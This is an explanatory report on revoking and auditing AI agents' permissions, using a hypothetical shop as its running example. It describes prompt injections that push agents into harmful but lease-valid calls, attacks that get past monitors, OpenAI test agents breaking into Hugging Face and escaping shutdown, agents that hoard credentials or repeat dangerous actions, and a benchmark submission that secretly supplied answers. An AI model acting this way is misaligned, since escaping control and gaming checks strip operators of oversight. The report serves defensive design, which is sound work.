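*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) sets a tighter limit, marking an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a message, which allows for one lost heartbeat. That is reasonable for a status display, where a mistake only causes a false alert. At the shop, a mistake would stop an agent from helping customers, so tolerating three lost heartbeats makes more sense.

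### Clocks that disagree

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) says the heartbeat bound holds "under its timing and key assumptions". The timing assumption is that the parent's and verifier's clocks roughly agree.

If the verifier's clock is slow, heartbeats seem younger than they are and the window grows. Deochake measured a window of 50 seconds with the clock 10 seconds behind and 70 seconds with it 30 seconds behind. If the clock is fast, heartbeats seem older and the window shrinks. Once the clock is more than 30 seconds ahead, the verifier refuses every agent. Gray and Cheriton had found a similar asymmetry with files. A workstation with a slow clock could keep using an expired lease, while one with a fast clock only caused extra traffic.

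Large clock errors are easy to prevent. According to Deochake, an ordinary uncorrected quartz clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, so it would take more than two weeks to be 30 seconds out. Standard network synchronisation keeps the error below a tenth of a second. The shop should monitor synchronisation, because a verifier that has stopped synchronising will seem to work normally for days.

The verifier should also refuse heartbeats dated in the future. Deochake's test program did so, but his published algorithm doesn't include the check. Without it, an agent could keep his optional shutdown signal, which is a signed heartbeat with the highest possible period number, and present it as a heartbeat that never expires.

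Some systems avoid comparing clocks. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026), a design for supercomputers, each machine sends heartbeats and receives leases in return. The machine measures each lease from the moment it sent the heartbeat, using a timer that only counts elapsed time, and subtracts a safety margin. A slow reply therefore shortens the lease. The drawback is that the operator has to trust the machine's software to calculate its own deadline.

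Deochake tested another option for places without reliable clocks. The parent numbers its heartbeats, and the verifier accepts one only if its number exceeds the last by no more than a set amount. As he describes it, this rule can't detect how long an agent has held an unused heartbeat. A dishonest agent could save one and use it long after the parent had stopped.

### Stolen keys

An attacker who steals an agent's key and current heartbeat can make calls in the agent's name. In Deochake's test, the real agent and the thief both had access while the parent was running. The verifier refused both of them 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped. The heartbeat limits the damage only once somebody has noticed the theft, because until then a thief who can receive new heartbeats can keep making calls.

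A stolen parent key is worse because the attacker can sign new heartbeats indefinitely, so shutting down the parent no longer stops the calls they authorise. The operator then has to message every verifier to replace the stored public key, although heartbeats were supposed to make such messages unnecessary. An offline verifier would keep accepting the forged heartbeats.

Deochake recommends keeping the parent's heartbeat key in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can use a key without revealing it. The parent's main identity key needs the same protection, because in his design the parent computes the heartbeat key from it.

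An enclave also doesn't help if an attacker takes control of the parent program and has it request new signatures. In Deochake's design, the parent can be an AI agent. The shop would do better to have a small, separate program sign the heartbeats. This program would read no customer messages, so a prompt injection couldn't reach it, and staff could switch it off directly.

### A valid lease and a bad call

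A fresh heartbeat shows that the agent still has authority, but not that the call is wise. In Deochake's protocol, the agent signs the challenge and the heartbeat but not the tool's name or arguments, so the proof looks the same whether the call corrects a postcode or sends a customer's new laptop to a stranger.

Suppose a message to the shop contains hidden text that makes the agent change the address on someone else's order. The parent is running, the heartbeat is four seconds old and all the signatures are valid, so the lease check passes. The enforcement point needs a rule about the call's content to stop it, such as one that lets an agent change only the orders of the customer it is talking to.

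Deochake acknowledges that heartbeats don't detect misbehaviour and relies on people or monitoring software for that. The shop therefore has to decide when heartbeats should stop. Surapani and colleagues list events that should lead to revocation, including the end of a task, a change of model or prompt, a leaked credential, unusual patterns of calls and a detected injection. If the signing program checks none of these, the heartbeats will continue as long as the program runs, whatever the agents are doing.

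### A lease that covers the details of a call

*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower kind of lease that limits the tool, the record and the arguments of a call. It also deals with a different danger, that the program behind a tool may have changed since the agent got permission to use it. For example, the shop's agent might still have valid access to a courier's booking tool after someone replaces the courier's software with a compromised version that copies customers' addresses.

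Before a protected call, a checking service examines the software on the courier's side and signs an appraisal of its current state. A lease issuer combines the appraisal with the agent's existing permission and the limits on the call. A gate in front of the courier's tool then checks the lease and the appraisal just before the tool runs. The strictness depends on the risk:

| Risk | What the call needs |
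|---|---|
| Low | Ordinary OAuth permission, if both sides allow it |
| Medium | A narrow lease and an appraisal that the system can reuse for a limited time |
| High | A fresher appraisal, a shorter or single-use lease, tighter limits and, where the rules require it, a signed receipt |

If the risk is unclear, the system can only move a call to a stricter class.

This resembles a risk-tiered scheme that uses leases for the middle tier. However, a lease confirms that the right software will handle this call, while a heartbeat confirms that the operator still vouches for the agent, so the shop could need both.

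Ding and colleagues tested five methods on four kinds of harmless task and six kinds of attack, with ten repetitions of each. The attacks included calling the wrong tool, adding a step to a chain of calls and changing a request while it was being sent. The table also gives the 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95% of normal calls finished:

| Method | Attacks blocked | 95th-percentile latency |
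|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | 0% | 12.20 ms |
| Appraisal when connecting | 0% | 17.30 ms |
| Rules that track earlier actions | 83.3% | 11.06 ms |
| Narrow permission without an appraisal | 66.7% | 11.57 ms |
| Full ACLE-MCP | 100% | 15.34 ms |

All five methods let every harmless task through. The full system's latency was about three milliseconds (25.7%) higher than with OAuth alone. That figure is imprecise, because it rests on 40 calls for each of the two methods, and two other methods that do more checking than OAuth alone were slightly faster than it. The test also simulated the appraisals, and real ones that rely on security hardware could take longer.

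The perfect score needs similar caution, because Ding and colleagues designed the attacks themselves and every repetition used the same six kinds. They also leave prompt injection out of scope. If hidden text leads the agent to request a permitted but harmful call, the system can issue a valid lease for it.

Their most useful result for the middle tier is about reusing appraisals. In one set of attacks, the software changed after the appraisal but before the call. When appraisals were valid for 50 milliseconds, the system blocked all of these attacks. At 500 milliseconds it blocked 60%, and at five seconds it blocked none. The percentages depend on the delays in the simulated attacks, so they don't carry over to 30-second heartbeats. But they show that a system that reuses a check can miss changes made before the next one.

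In another test, the number of appraisals rose from 27 to 210 without reuse. Latency rose by only about 7%, though that might also be different with real hardware.

### Acting first and allowing time to cancel

The main alternative for the middle tier is to notify the operator and allow a short time to cancel, such as the 30 seconds in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. AWS's version doesn't specify any time for cancelling.

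To allow cancelling, the system can hold the action back until the time is up, which works even for an email, or act at once and undo the action if someone objects. Undoing is often harder. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that developers can't add an undo afterwards, because undoing depends on what the action left intact. In one case it mentions, the backups disappeared along with the database.

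*NaSh* (2025), a design for operating a computer through written requests to a language model, proposes that every tool report whether and how its actions can be undone. Some tools can undo an action only for a limited time, some can reverse it but not return the money it cost, and some can't undo anything. If one call triggers others, the earliest deadline applies to all of them. The shop could use these reports when sorting its tools, and hold back any medium-risk action that it can't reliably undo.

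Notifications and heartbeats protect against different failures. If hidden text makes an agent change one address, the heartbeat check lets the call through, but a person who reads the notification may notice the problem. Once the shop decides to stop an agent, the heartbeats cut it off in about 40 seconds. With notifications alone, someone would have to cancel each new call until the agent's ordinary credentials expired.

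A notification helps only if someone reads it in time. People approved many dangerous actions even when a prompt made them stop and choose, and a notification is easier to ignore. Neither *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* nor AWS reports how often people cancel a harmful action before the deadline.

For address changes, the shop can hold the new address as pending until the warehouse packs the parcel, which may be hours later rather than 30 seconds. It can also send the notification to the customer instead, using the contact details already on file. The customer knows whether they are moving house, gets one message rather than 9,600, and has a good reason to read it.

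## What can still happen after permission is withdrawn?

Suppose a prompt injection makes the shop's agents send parcels to the wrong addresses. The time between the first wrong change and the last effect has four stages:

time from first harm to last effect = detection + decision + revocation window + completion

The detection period ends when a person or a program notices the problem, and the decision period ends when someone orders a stop. The heartbeats then stop, and the revocation window lasts until the enforcement point refuses the agents' calls. Completion is the time other systems need to finish work they have already accepted.

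The times below are invented, except for the 40-second window. At 400 changes an hour, and if every change is wrong, the damage grows as follows:

| Stage | Time | Further wrong changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 hour | 400 |
| Decision | 30 minutes | 200 |
| Revocation window | 40 seconds | 4 or 5 |
| Completion | 10 minutes | None, but earlier ones can still take effect |

The revocation window accounts for less than 1% of the wrong changes. If the shop used five-minute tokens instead of heartbeats, it would have about 29 more wrong changes to correct. If it noticed the problem after ten minutes instead of an hour, it would have 333 fewer.

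A short window helps much more when the first two stages are also short. If a program spotted the unusual changes within 20 seconds and stopped the heartbeats itself, the window would make up two thirds of the time in which the agents could do harm.

### Noticing the problem and deciding to stop

Automatic monitoring can speed up detection, but it can miss a lot. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports on Anthropic's monitoring tests from its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitor ten times. Half of the attacks got past the monitor every time, and only eight were caught every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the figures may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

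In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's technical report dates the main intrusion to 11–13 July. The company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began to contain it on 20 July. It therefore took about eight days to detect the activity and about one more to decide to contain it.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test. On-call staff investigated but advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, the company revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents got onto the internet through a different flaw.

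OpenAI has since set a 30-minute deadline for deciding whether to pause activity after an alert, according to a letter it sent to members of Congress on 2 September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). For now, alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they can establish within that time that the alert is false. The company's goal is automatic shutdown for severe problems.

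This is a sensible default because an unanswered question leads to a pause. It might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, though, because responders can investigate an alert and still wrongly dismiss it. Axios reports that OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that the 30 minutes are for verifying an alert. OpenAI has not published how long it takes in total to stop an agent after an alert. Goryachev advises companies to measure this time in a real test and to decide who may stop an agent at 11 pm on a Saturday.

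The shop could pause its agents as soon as an alert arrives and investigate afterwards. A false alarm would delay some address changes by half an hour, but waiting to verify a real one could allow 200 wrong changes. A hospital or a power company might not be able to pause its agents as easily.

Stopping an agent can take several steps. Okta, which sells identity-management software, describes a kill switch for AI agents that an administrator has to operate by hand. The administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them. Unusual behaviour doesn't trigger the switch, so Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for staff.

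MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, offers a switch that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The narrower options could make it easier to decide to use the switch, since staff may hesitate to shut down every agent over one doubtful alert.

A stop can fail even when the decision to trigger it is automated. According to *OpenAI's Own AI Agent Swarm Autonomously Hacks Hugging Face Infrastructure*, a page by the security vendor PointGuard AI that cites Fortune, automatic shutdown partly failed when another OpenAI agent escaped on 20 September.

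### How work outlives a credential

After the enforcement point starts refusing the agents' calls, work they began earlier may continue elsewhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* lists many ways in which this can happen. Four of them could easily occur at the shop:

| Form | Example | Why it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Queued job | An address change waits for the warehouse software | The queue accepted it before the stop |
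| Delegated credential | A courier-booking program holds a token that the agent obtained for it | The token has its own expiry time |
| Scheduled task | The agent has set up a nightly email to customers | The scheduler sends it without the agent |
| Prepared operation | A courier holds a reserved collection | The courier can confirm it without checking permission again |

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) suggests a way to stop queued jobs from running on outdated permission. The system keeps a version number, the epoch, which goes up whenever the agent's authority changes. In the paper's example, a trading agent gets permission for an order under epoch 41, and the order joins a queue. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. The program that places orders compares the two epochs just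 before acting and refuses the order, so the agent has to ask again under the new limit. Without this check, a program that treats everything in the queue as approved would still place the order.

### A stopped agent whose booking goes ahead

An operator can see every usual sign of a successful stop while work continues. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* gives a counterexample with a remote worker, a program that does jobs under two independent sources of authority, A and B. At the shop, the worker might book couriers for the sales team (A) and the returns team (B). The problem then develops as follows:

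1. A sales agent reserves a collection with a courier and puts a message in a queue for the worker to confirm it.
2. The shop cancels the agent's task, and the software acknowledges the cancellation.
3. The shop revokes the agent's token.
4. The agent's program exits.
5. The worker reads the message and confirms the collection, and the parcel leaves for the wrong address.

Steps 2 to 4 all succeed, but none of them affects the queue or the courier. The acknowledgement in step 2 is particularly weak evidence, because cancellation under the Model Context Protocol and A2A (a standard for communication between agents) is only a request to stop.

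The shop could shut down the worker too, but that would stop the returns team's valid bookings. If it leaves the worker running without checking each job, the sales agent's bad booking could go through on the returns team's authority. The shop needs to end the sales agent's jobs wherever they are and let the returns team's jobs continue.

### A cut, fences and an account of work in transit

The paper's protocol begins with a cut, in which a central ledger retires A's current grant of authority. After that, nobody can issue or extend permissions under the grant. In the same step, the ledger freezes a list of the services involved and the messages already sent between them. The cut alone does not stop jobs that already have permission.

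When permission is withdrawn, each service that can cause an effect sets up a fence, a rule that refuses any later action under that permission. If a request arrives while notice of the withdrawal is still spreading, the service checks its own log to see whether the request came before or after the fence, which avoids comparing clocks at different companies. For example, if a courier accepted a shop's booking before its fence was in place, the booking stands and the courier sends the shop a receipt.

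The protocol also has to account for work in transit. Suppose the warehouse reports an empty outbox just before sending a message, and the courier reports an empty inbox just before receiving it. Both reports are true, but together they miss the message. The protocol gives every message an identifier and requires three sets to match exactly:

messages sent under the retired grant = messages on the frozen list = messages with a final outcome

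A message has a final outcome when a known job has accepted it, a fence has refused it, or it has expired. The protocol compares identifiers instead of counting messages because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out in a count.

The worker can continue a shared job if it gets current permission from B for exactly the same operation. If the job requires permission from both A and B, B's permission alone isn't enough.

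The protocol ends with one of three verdicts: A's retired grant can no longer cause new effects, some of its work is still live, or the evidence is incomplete. A timeout never counts as proof that the work has stopped.

The protocol's designers tested it in 17 runs, and all of them had the expected outcome. Seven of the runs tested whether a late action under the old grant would still go through:

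| Controls in place | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Cut and fence, followed by a restart | 1 | Refused |
| Cut and fence, with a program that had loaded old data | 1 | Refused |

The fence caused the difference in outcome. The other ten runs covered cases such as a message still in transit, a service that supplied no evidence and a job that moved to B's authority. A separately written checker agreed with the results of all 17 runs and rejected 44 deliberately altered records.

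The tests used harmless simulated actions and no outside services. They are good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but they don't show that a courier or payment company could support the protocol.

The guarantee also depends on the operator listing every service and route through which the old grant could be used. Each service must enforce its fence and report its status accurately. If a service has no fence, no reliable status and no enforced expiry date, the verdict stays incomplete, because a delayed job can look the same from outside as a finished one. A permanent network failure can also prevent a positive verdict. Even after a positive verdict, the shop must still deal with whatever the services accepted before their fences took effect.

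### When the framework doesn't stop

Stops can also fail inside the software that runs the agent. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested approval pauses, cancellation and time limits in six open-source frameworks for building agents. He used small programs with fixed steps instead of a language model, so the model's choices couldn't affect the results:

| Framework | Other actions run during an approval pause | Action finishes after cancellation | Action finishes despite a time limit |
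|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Yes | Yes, and the error appears only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside.

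The first problem occurs when an agent requests two actions in the same step. Suppose it asks to refund the hotel £5,000 and to email the hotel that the money is on its way. The refund waits for approval, but the email goes out. If the manager then rejects the refund, she can't take back the email.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out when actions still run during a pause for approval. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval ran, and none of the 694 later actions did. He acknowledges that no framework formally promises to pause the whole run, but he infers that promise from the controls' names and documentation, which is how many operators would read them.

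How often this matters depends on the model. On ten tasks that Khan wrote for the purpose, GPT-4o combined an action that needed approval with another in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. Newer models may behave differently. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the problem didn't arise unless an injected instruction caused it.

Cancellation failed in the five Python frameworks when a tool was running in a background thread, a part of the program that continues on its own. The caller learned that the run had stopped, but the tool then completed its action. In three of these frameworks, Khan also tested tools that the framework could interrupt, and cancelling them worked. LangGraph.js let the action finish even without a background thread.

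Khan found a similar contrast in Temporal, software for running long jobs reliably. A job that regularly checked in with Temporal detected the cancellation and took no further action. The same job without these check-ins completed its action after the caller had received confirmation that it was cancelled.

His solution is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass, much like the shop's enforcement point. In his tests, it blocked all the failures he had measured and added about one millisecond to each change. It works only if tools have no other way to act on outside systems. As with approved refunds, the last check has to come just before the change.

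### Old policies in an agent's memory

An agent can also keep following a rule that the shop has withdrawn. Many agents store notes from earlier work and look them up later. Some memory systems mark an outdated note as invalid but keep it so that staff can reconstruct what happened.

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it. In the main test, two setups returned both policies and ranked the old one first. These were Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 after the researchers turned off its default filter.

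The agents saw the text of both policies but no indication of which one was invalid. They chose the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials, and rates ranged from 15% to 60% across models. Telling them to disregard outdated facts lowered the overall rate only to 37.2%. When the researchers removed invalid notes before the agents could read them, the rate fell to zero.

Filtering was less effective after an agent had recorded its own decision. In another experiment, agents had access to realistic but harmless imitation tools, and they used a dangerous one in 62 of 360 runs. A second agent then read the first agent's notes and answered an ordinary work question. It repeated the dangerous action in 42 of the 62 runs without filtering, and in 13 of the 62 when the researchers filtered out invalid notes. The first agent's note was new, and nobody had marked it as invalid, so it passed the filter.

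These 62 runs came from four invented scenarios and one memory system, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. But the same problem could easily arise at the shop, where one agent might record an exception it granted under an old returns policy and another might treat that exception as a precedent.

Shen and colleagues also tried a filter that blocked dangerous commands at the tool. The first agent used a dangerous tool just as often as before, because the old policy led it to take actions the filter's rules didn't cover. The shop should therefore keep its current limits at the enforcement point. If it lowers the limit for automatic refunds from £50 to £20, the enforcement point can refuse a £40 refund even if the agent remembers the old limit. It can't as easily detect a false promise in an email, so the shop should also search the agents' notes for decisions based on the old policy.

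### What no revocation can undo

Withdrawing permission can't unsend an email, recover an address that has reached an outsider or restore a deleted file that has no backup. The shop may be able to repair some of the harm, for example by asking the hotel to return an overpayment. But that request is a new action that needs its own permission, and the hotel may refuse.

The shop must therefore still be able to correct a medium-tier call after all four stages, which take about 101 minutes in the example. Before then, an agent or a queued job could overwrite the staff's corrections. An address change can run on a lease if the parcel will leave more than 101 minutes later. Otherwise, it needs approval, unless the warehouse can hold the parcel. If the shop detected problems within ten minutes and paused its agents immediately, it could reduce this limit to about 21 minutes.

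The shop also needs enough staff time to make the corrections. Fixing 604 wrong addresses at two minutes each would take about 20 hours. Its limit on total refunds without approval must apply to the full period in which agents may continue unnoticed. Large payments and exports of customer data belong in the high tier however short the revocation window is, because a single call may cause harm that the shop can't reverse.

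## What can a periodic audit of low-risk calls achieve?

Nobody approves the shop's 90,300 daily lookups before they run, so the shop learns about a harmful one only from a complaint, an alert or the log. A periodic audit can find recurring faults, give staff a chance to repair the damage and show which calls belong in a stricter tier, but it can't stop the calls it covers because they have already run.

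To do this, the shop needs a log that the agent can't alter and enough context to judge each call. It also needs a rule for choosing which calls to review, a reviewer who can recognise a bad call, and a consequence when the reviewer finds one.

### A log that reveals changes

The enforcement point should write the log, because an agent that could edit its own records could erase the evidence of a bad call. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that keeps authorisation on a separate machine from the agent, each row of the log contains a sequence number *n*, the hash of the previous row and its own hash:

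hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, contents of row n)

Suppose someone edits row 500 to hide which order the agent read. The row's contents no longer match its hash. If the person recomputes that hash, row 501 still contains the old one, so they have to rewrite every later row. A checking program recomputes the chain from the first row and reports the first break.

A person with full control of the database can rewrite the whole chain, or cut off its last rows, without leaving a break. The shop can detect this only by comparing the log with a hash it stored earlier in a place that person can't change, such as write-once storage. If the shop stores a hash every hour, that person could still rewrite the rows added since the last stored hash.

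Outsiders may want more assurance because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, they still have to trust a company that runs its own log. A customer in a dispute with the shop would have better evidence if an independent service held the hashes. Proofs based on these hashes can be small if the log arranges them in a tree. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events, equivalent to more than two years of the shop's calls, needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

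None of these methods can reveal a call that never reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The shop can check for gaps by comparing its log with the order database's record of queries. If the database recorded 90,300 lookups and the log contains 90,100, 200 calls probably reached the database by a route that isn't logged.

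### Enough context to judge a call

A log entry such as "read order 1182" is useless to a reviewer who can't tell why the agent read it. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording the task, the call's arguments and result, the enforcement point's decision and the rule it applied, and the chain of people and agents behind the call. In an industry survey they cite, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

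Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, used a simulated refund desk to measure how much context matters. He took 100 correct runs by a scripted agent and created 300 faulty ones, each with one inserted fault. In one type of fault, the agent paid a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. A language model with 14 billion parameters then reviewed the runs.

Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. When the model saw only the customer's request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was guessing. When it saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

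Only 100 correct runs were tested, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of flags would be right. The model was also poor at checking the reply itself. The inserted faults included four invented promises to the customer. The model caught one of them every time, but the other three only once in 42 attempts. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged every correct run.

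A program with eight fixed rules also caught every skipped eligibility check without false alarms, so the shop doesn't need a language model to detect faults like this one.

Recording this much context creates a privacy problem because it fills the log with customers' personal data. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the details and makes them unreadable after a set period, but keeps the hashes and decisions. The chain can still be checked, but a reviewer can no longer see what was in an old call.

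### How many calls to review

Suppose the shop reviews each low-risk call with probability *q*, chosen at random and independently. One bad call escapes review with probability 1 − q. If there are *k* bad calls, the probability that all of them escape is:

P(all escape) = (1 − q)ᵏ

| Bad calls | All escape at 1% sampling | All escape at 5% sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
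| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 5% | Less than 0.001% |

At 30 seconds a call, reviewing a 1% sample takes seven and a half hours a day, and reviewing 5% takes nearly 38. One full-time reviewer can therefore detect a fault that affects hundreds of lookups, but will almost certainly miss a single bad one. Even if the reviewer checks 903 calls and finds nothing wrong, about 300 of that day's 90,300 calls could still be bad.

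The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad call in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only a share *r* of them, *q* becomes *q* × *r*. With 1% sampling and the invented 70% detection rate used earlier for approvals, the audit has a 50% chance of missing all of 100 bad calls and a 12% chance of missing all of 300.

A longer interval between audits delays the discovery of a fault. Suppose a fault causes 100 bad lookups a day and the reviewer recognises every bad call in the sample. If the shop audits at the end of each day, it has a 63% chance of finding the fault on the first day and a 95% chance by the third. On average, the agents make about 158 bad lookups before the shop finds the fault. A weekly audit at the same sampling rate has a 99.9% chance of finding it, but only after 700 bad lookups. Both schedules require the same number of reviews, so the shop should spread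 them over the week.

It can also review suspicious calls more often. Suppose 3,000 of the daily lookups concern an order whose customer has no open conversation with the shop. Some will have a good reason, such as a courier's question, but they deserve more attention than the other 87,300. The table compares two ways of spending 903 reviews:

| | Same rate for all calls | More reviews of unmatched calls |
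|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the 3,000 unmatched lookups | 30 | 600 |
| Reviews of the other 87,300 | 873 | 303 |
| Chance of missing all of 10 bad unmatched lookups | 90% | 11% |
| Chance of missing all of 100 bad lookups among the others | 37% | 71% |

Risk-weighted sampling works much better if the shop has guessed correctly where the bad calls are, and worse if it hasn't, so the shop should also review some calls at random in every group. The software should choose the sample after the calls have run, so that neither the agent nor an attacker can know in advance which calls a person will review.

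### Permitting first and checking later

The idea of allowing an action and reviewing it afterwards dates back to at least the 1990s. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-Formed and Partially-Formed Transactions for UNIX*, observed that security systems rarely consider the risk of refusing access. He proposed optimistic access control, which assumes that an access is legitimate and relies on audit and recovery when it isn't. His Solaris prototype still enforced limits on these accesses.

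When the low-risk calls are lookups, a periodic audit can find a leak but can't reverse it, since nobody can take back an address that has got out. Allowing lookups first and auditing them later suits data that would do little harm in the wrong hands, such as stock levels.

A second line of work treats an audit as a contest. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, consider a hospital that can inspect only one of several accesses to patients' records. The hospital chooses how likely it is to inspect each access and how severely it will punish a violation. An employee who knows this policy then picks the most rewarding violation. The employee's expected gain from opening a particular record is:

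p × (A − x) + (1 − p) × U

Here *p* is the probability of an inspection, *U* is the gain without an inspection, *A* is the gain with one before any punishment, and *x* is the punishment on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose *U* is 0.2 and *A* is 0. With the maximum punishment, inspecting one record chosen at random from six reduces the expected gain from snooping to zero. If the hospital halves the punishment, one inspection is enough for only three records. If it doesn't punish at all, an employee gains from snooping unless the hospital inspects every record.

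Staff who fear heavy fines may work less well, so Blocki and colleagues choose the inspections and the punishment together. Their algorithm comes as close as desired to the best combination. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspectors who can each review only certain cases, as when managers audit only their own staff. Imperfect inspections are harder to handle, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists noisy or partial verification among the problems still open for its own audit policies.

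### Can an audit deter an agent?

The sampling formula works equally well for a malicious employee, a confused agent and a software bug, provided that they can't influence which calls are sampled. The results about punishment, however, assume someone who weighs a likely penalty against a gain.

The shop's agent doesn't fit that assumption well. It has no wages to lose, and a penalty after an audit doesn't change the model unless someone retrains it. An agent that follows a prompt injection is pursuing the attacker's goal, and the shop may be unable to penalise the attacker.

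Penalties might work during training. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) applies audits and fines to neural networks as they learn to play a game, so the networks learn partly from the fines. A business that rents a finished model can't train it this way, but it can still use penalties to influence people, for example through a contract with a tool's supplier.

The theory is more useful for deciding where to inspect. An attacker who knows that the shop rarely reviews lookups during open conversations will use those conversations. Random inspections make this less attractive only if detection reduces the attacker's gain. Once the attacker has the stolen addresses, *A* is almost as large as *U*, so an audit deters very little.

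### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals have long allowed some access first and checked it later. A doctor may urgently need the record of a patient who isn't on their list, so many systems let staff override the normal restriction, which is known as breaking the glass. The user usually gives a reason, and the hospital can review the access afterwards. This is sensible as long as overrides are rare.

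Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital's access logs. Staff used exceptions to its access controls so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. They concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible, because it was huge and many of the reasons staff gave were standard phrases or otherwise uninformative.

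*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users did so. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a student thesis, simulated such a system and found that checking even a few percent of the exceptions at a large hospital would be a very large job. Helsetilsynet, Norway's health supervision authority, inspected two large hospital trusts in 2006 and reported in *Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt* that, because controls were weak, staff who snooped in records ran little risk of discovery.

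*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, a later study by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, shows that volume isn't the only difficulty. It examined access to genetic reports at a hospital in Porto. Portuguese law restricts these reports to certain specialists. From May 2009, anyone else who tried to open one saw a warning and had to give a reason.

Over the next 44 months, users outside the authorised group made 5,608 attempts. They gave up after the warning in 45% of cases and went ahead in the other 3,071. One person could easily read the resulting 70 or so overrides a month, but couldn't tell from the reasons given whether users went ahead for patient care or out of curiosity. The most common choice was a ready-made statement that the matter was urgent, and one user typed the same explanation, that they had ordered the patient's test, 124 times.

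The Porto log revealed more about the rules than about individual users. People outside the authorised group made 91% of all attempts, and many said they were treating the patient. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the list of authorised users may have been wrong. Rostad and Edsberg similarly found that the more informative reasons in their log suggested how to meet staff's needs without exceptions. Hospitals can therefore reduce the work of later audits by using the findings to correct the rules.

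Hospitals can also reduce the load by explaining routine accesses automatically. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) proposed showing patients a short reason for each access to their record, which software could derive from the hospital's workflow data. These explanations covered more than 94% of accesses, according to a review of the field, *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026).

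If the shop could explain 94% of its lookups by matching them to open conversations, about 5,400 a day would remain unexplained. Reading all of these would still take 45 hours, but one reviewer could check a sixth of them instead of a hundredth of all lookups. An explanation doesn't prove that an access was proper, though. A nurse can open the record of a patient on her own ward out of curiosity, and an injected instruction can make an agent misuse the order it is supposed to be reading.

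### Automated review of agent logs

Language models can read far more logs than people can, though recent tests show limits as well as promise. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) presents Meerkat, a system that groups similar logs and then has an agent search the groups for violations. It can also detect harm that is visible only across several logs.

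They ran Meerkat on 364 logs from the submission then ranked first on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line. This automated audit found files, missed by others, that the submitter had used to secretly give the agent correct answers. When the researchers replaced the affected results with those of the next-best submission using the same model, the first-ranked submission's pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and it dropped to 14th place.

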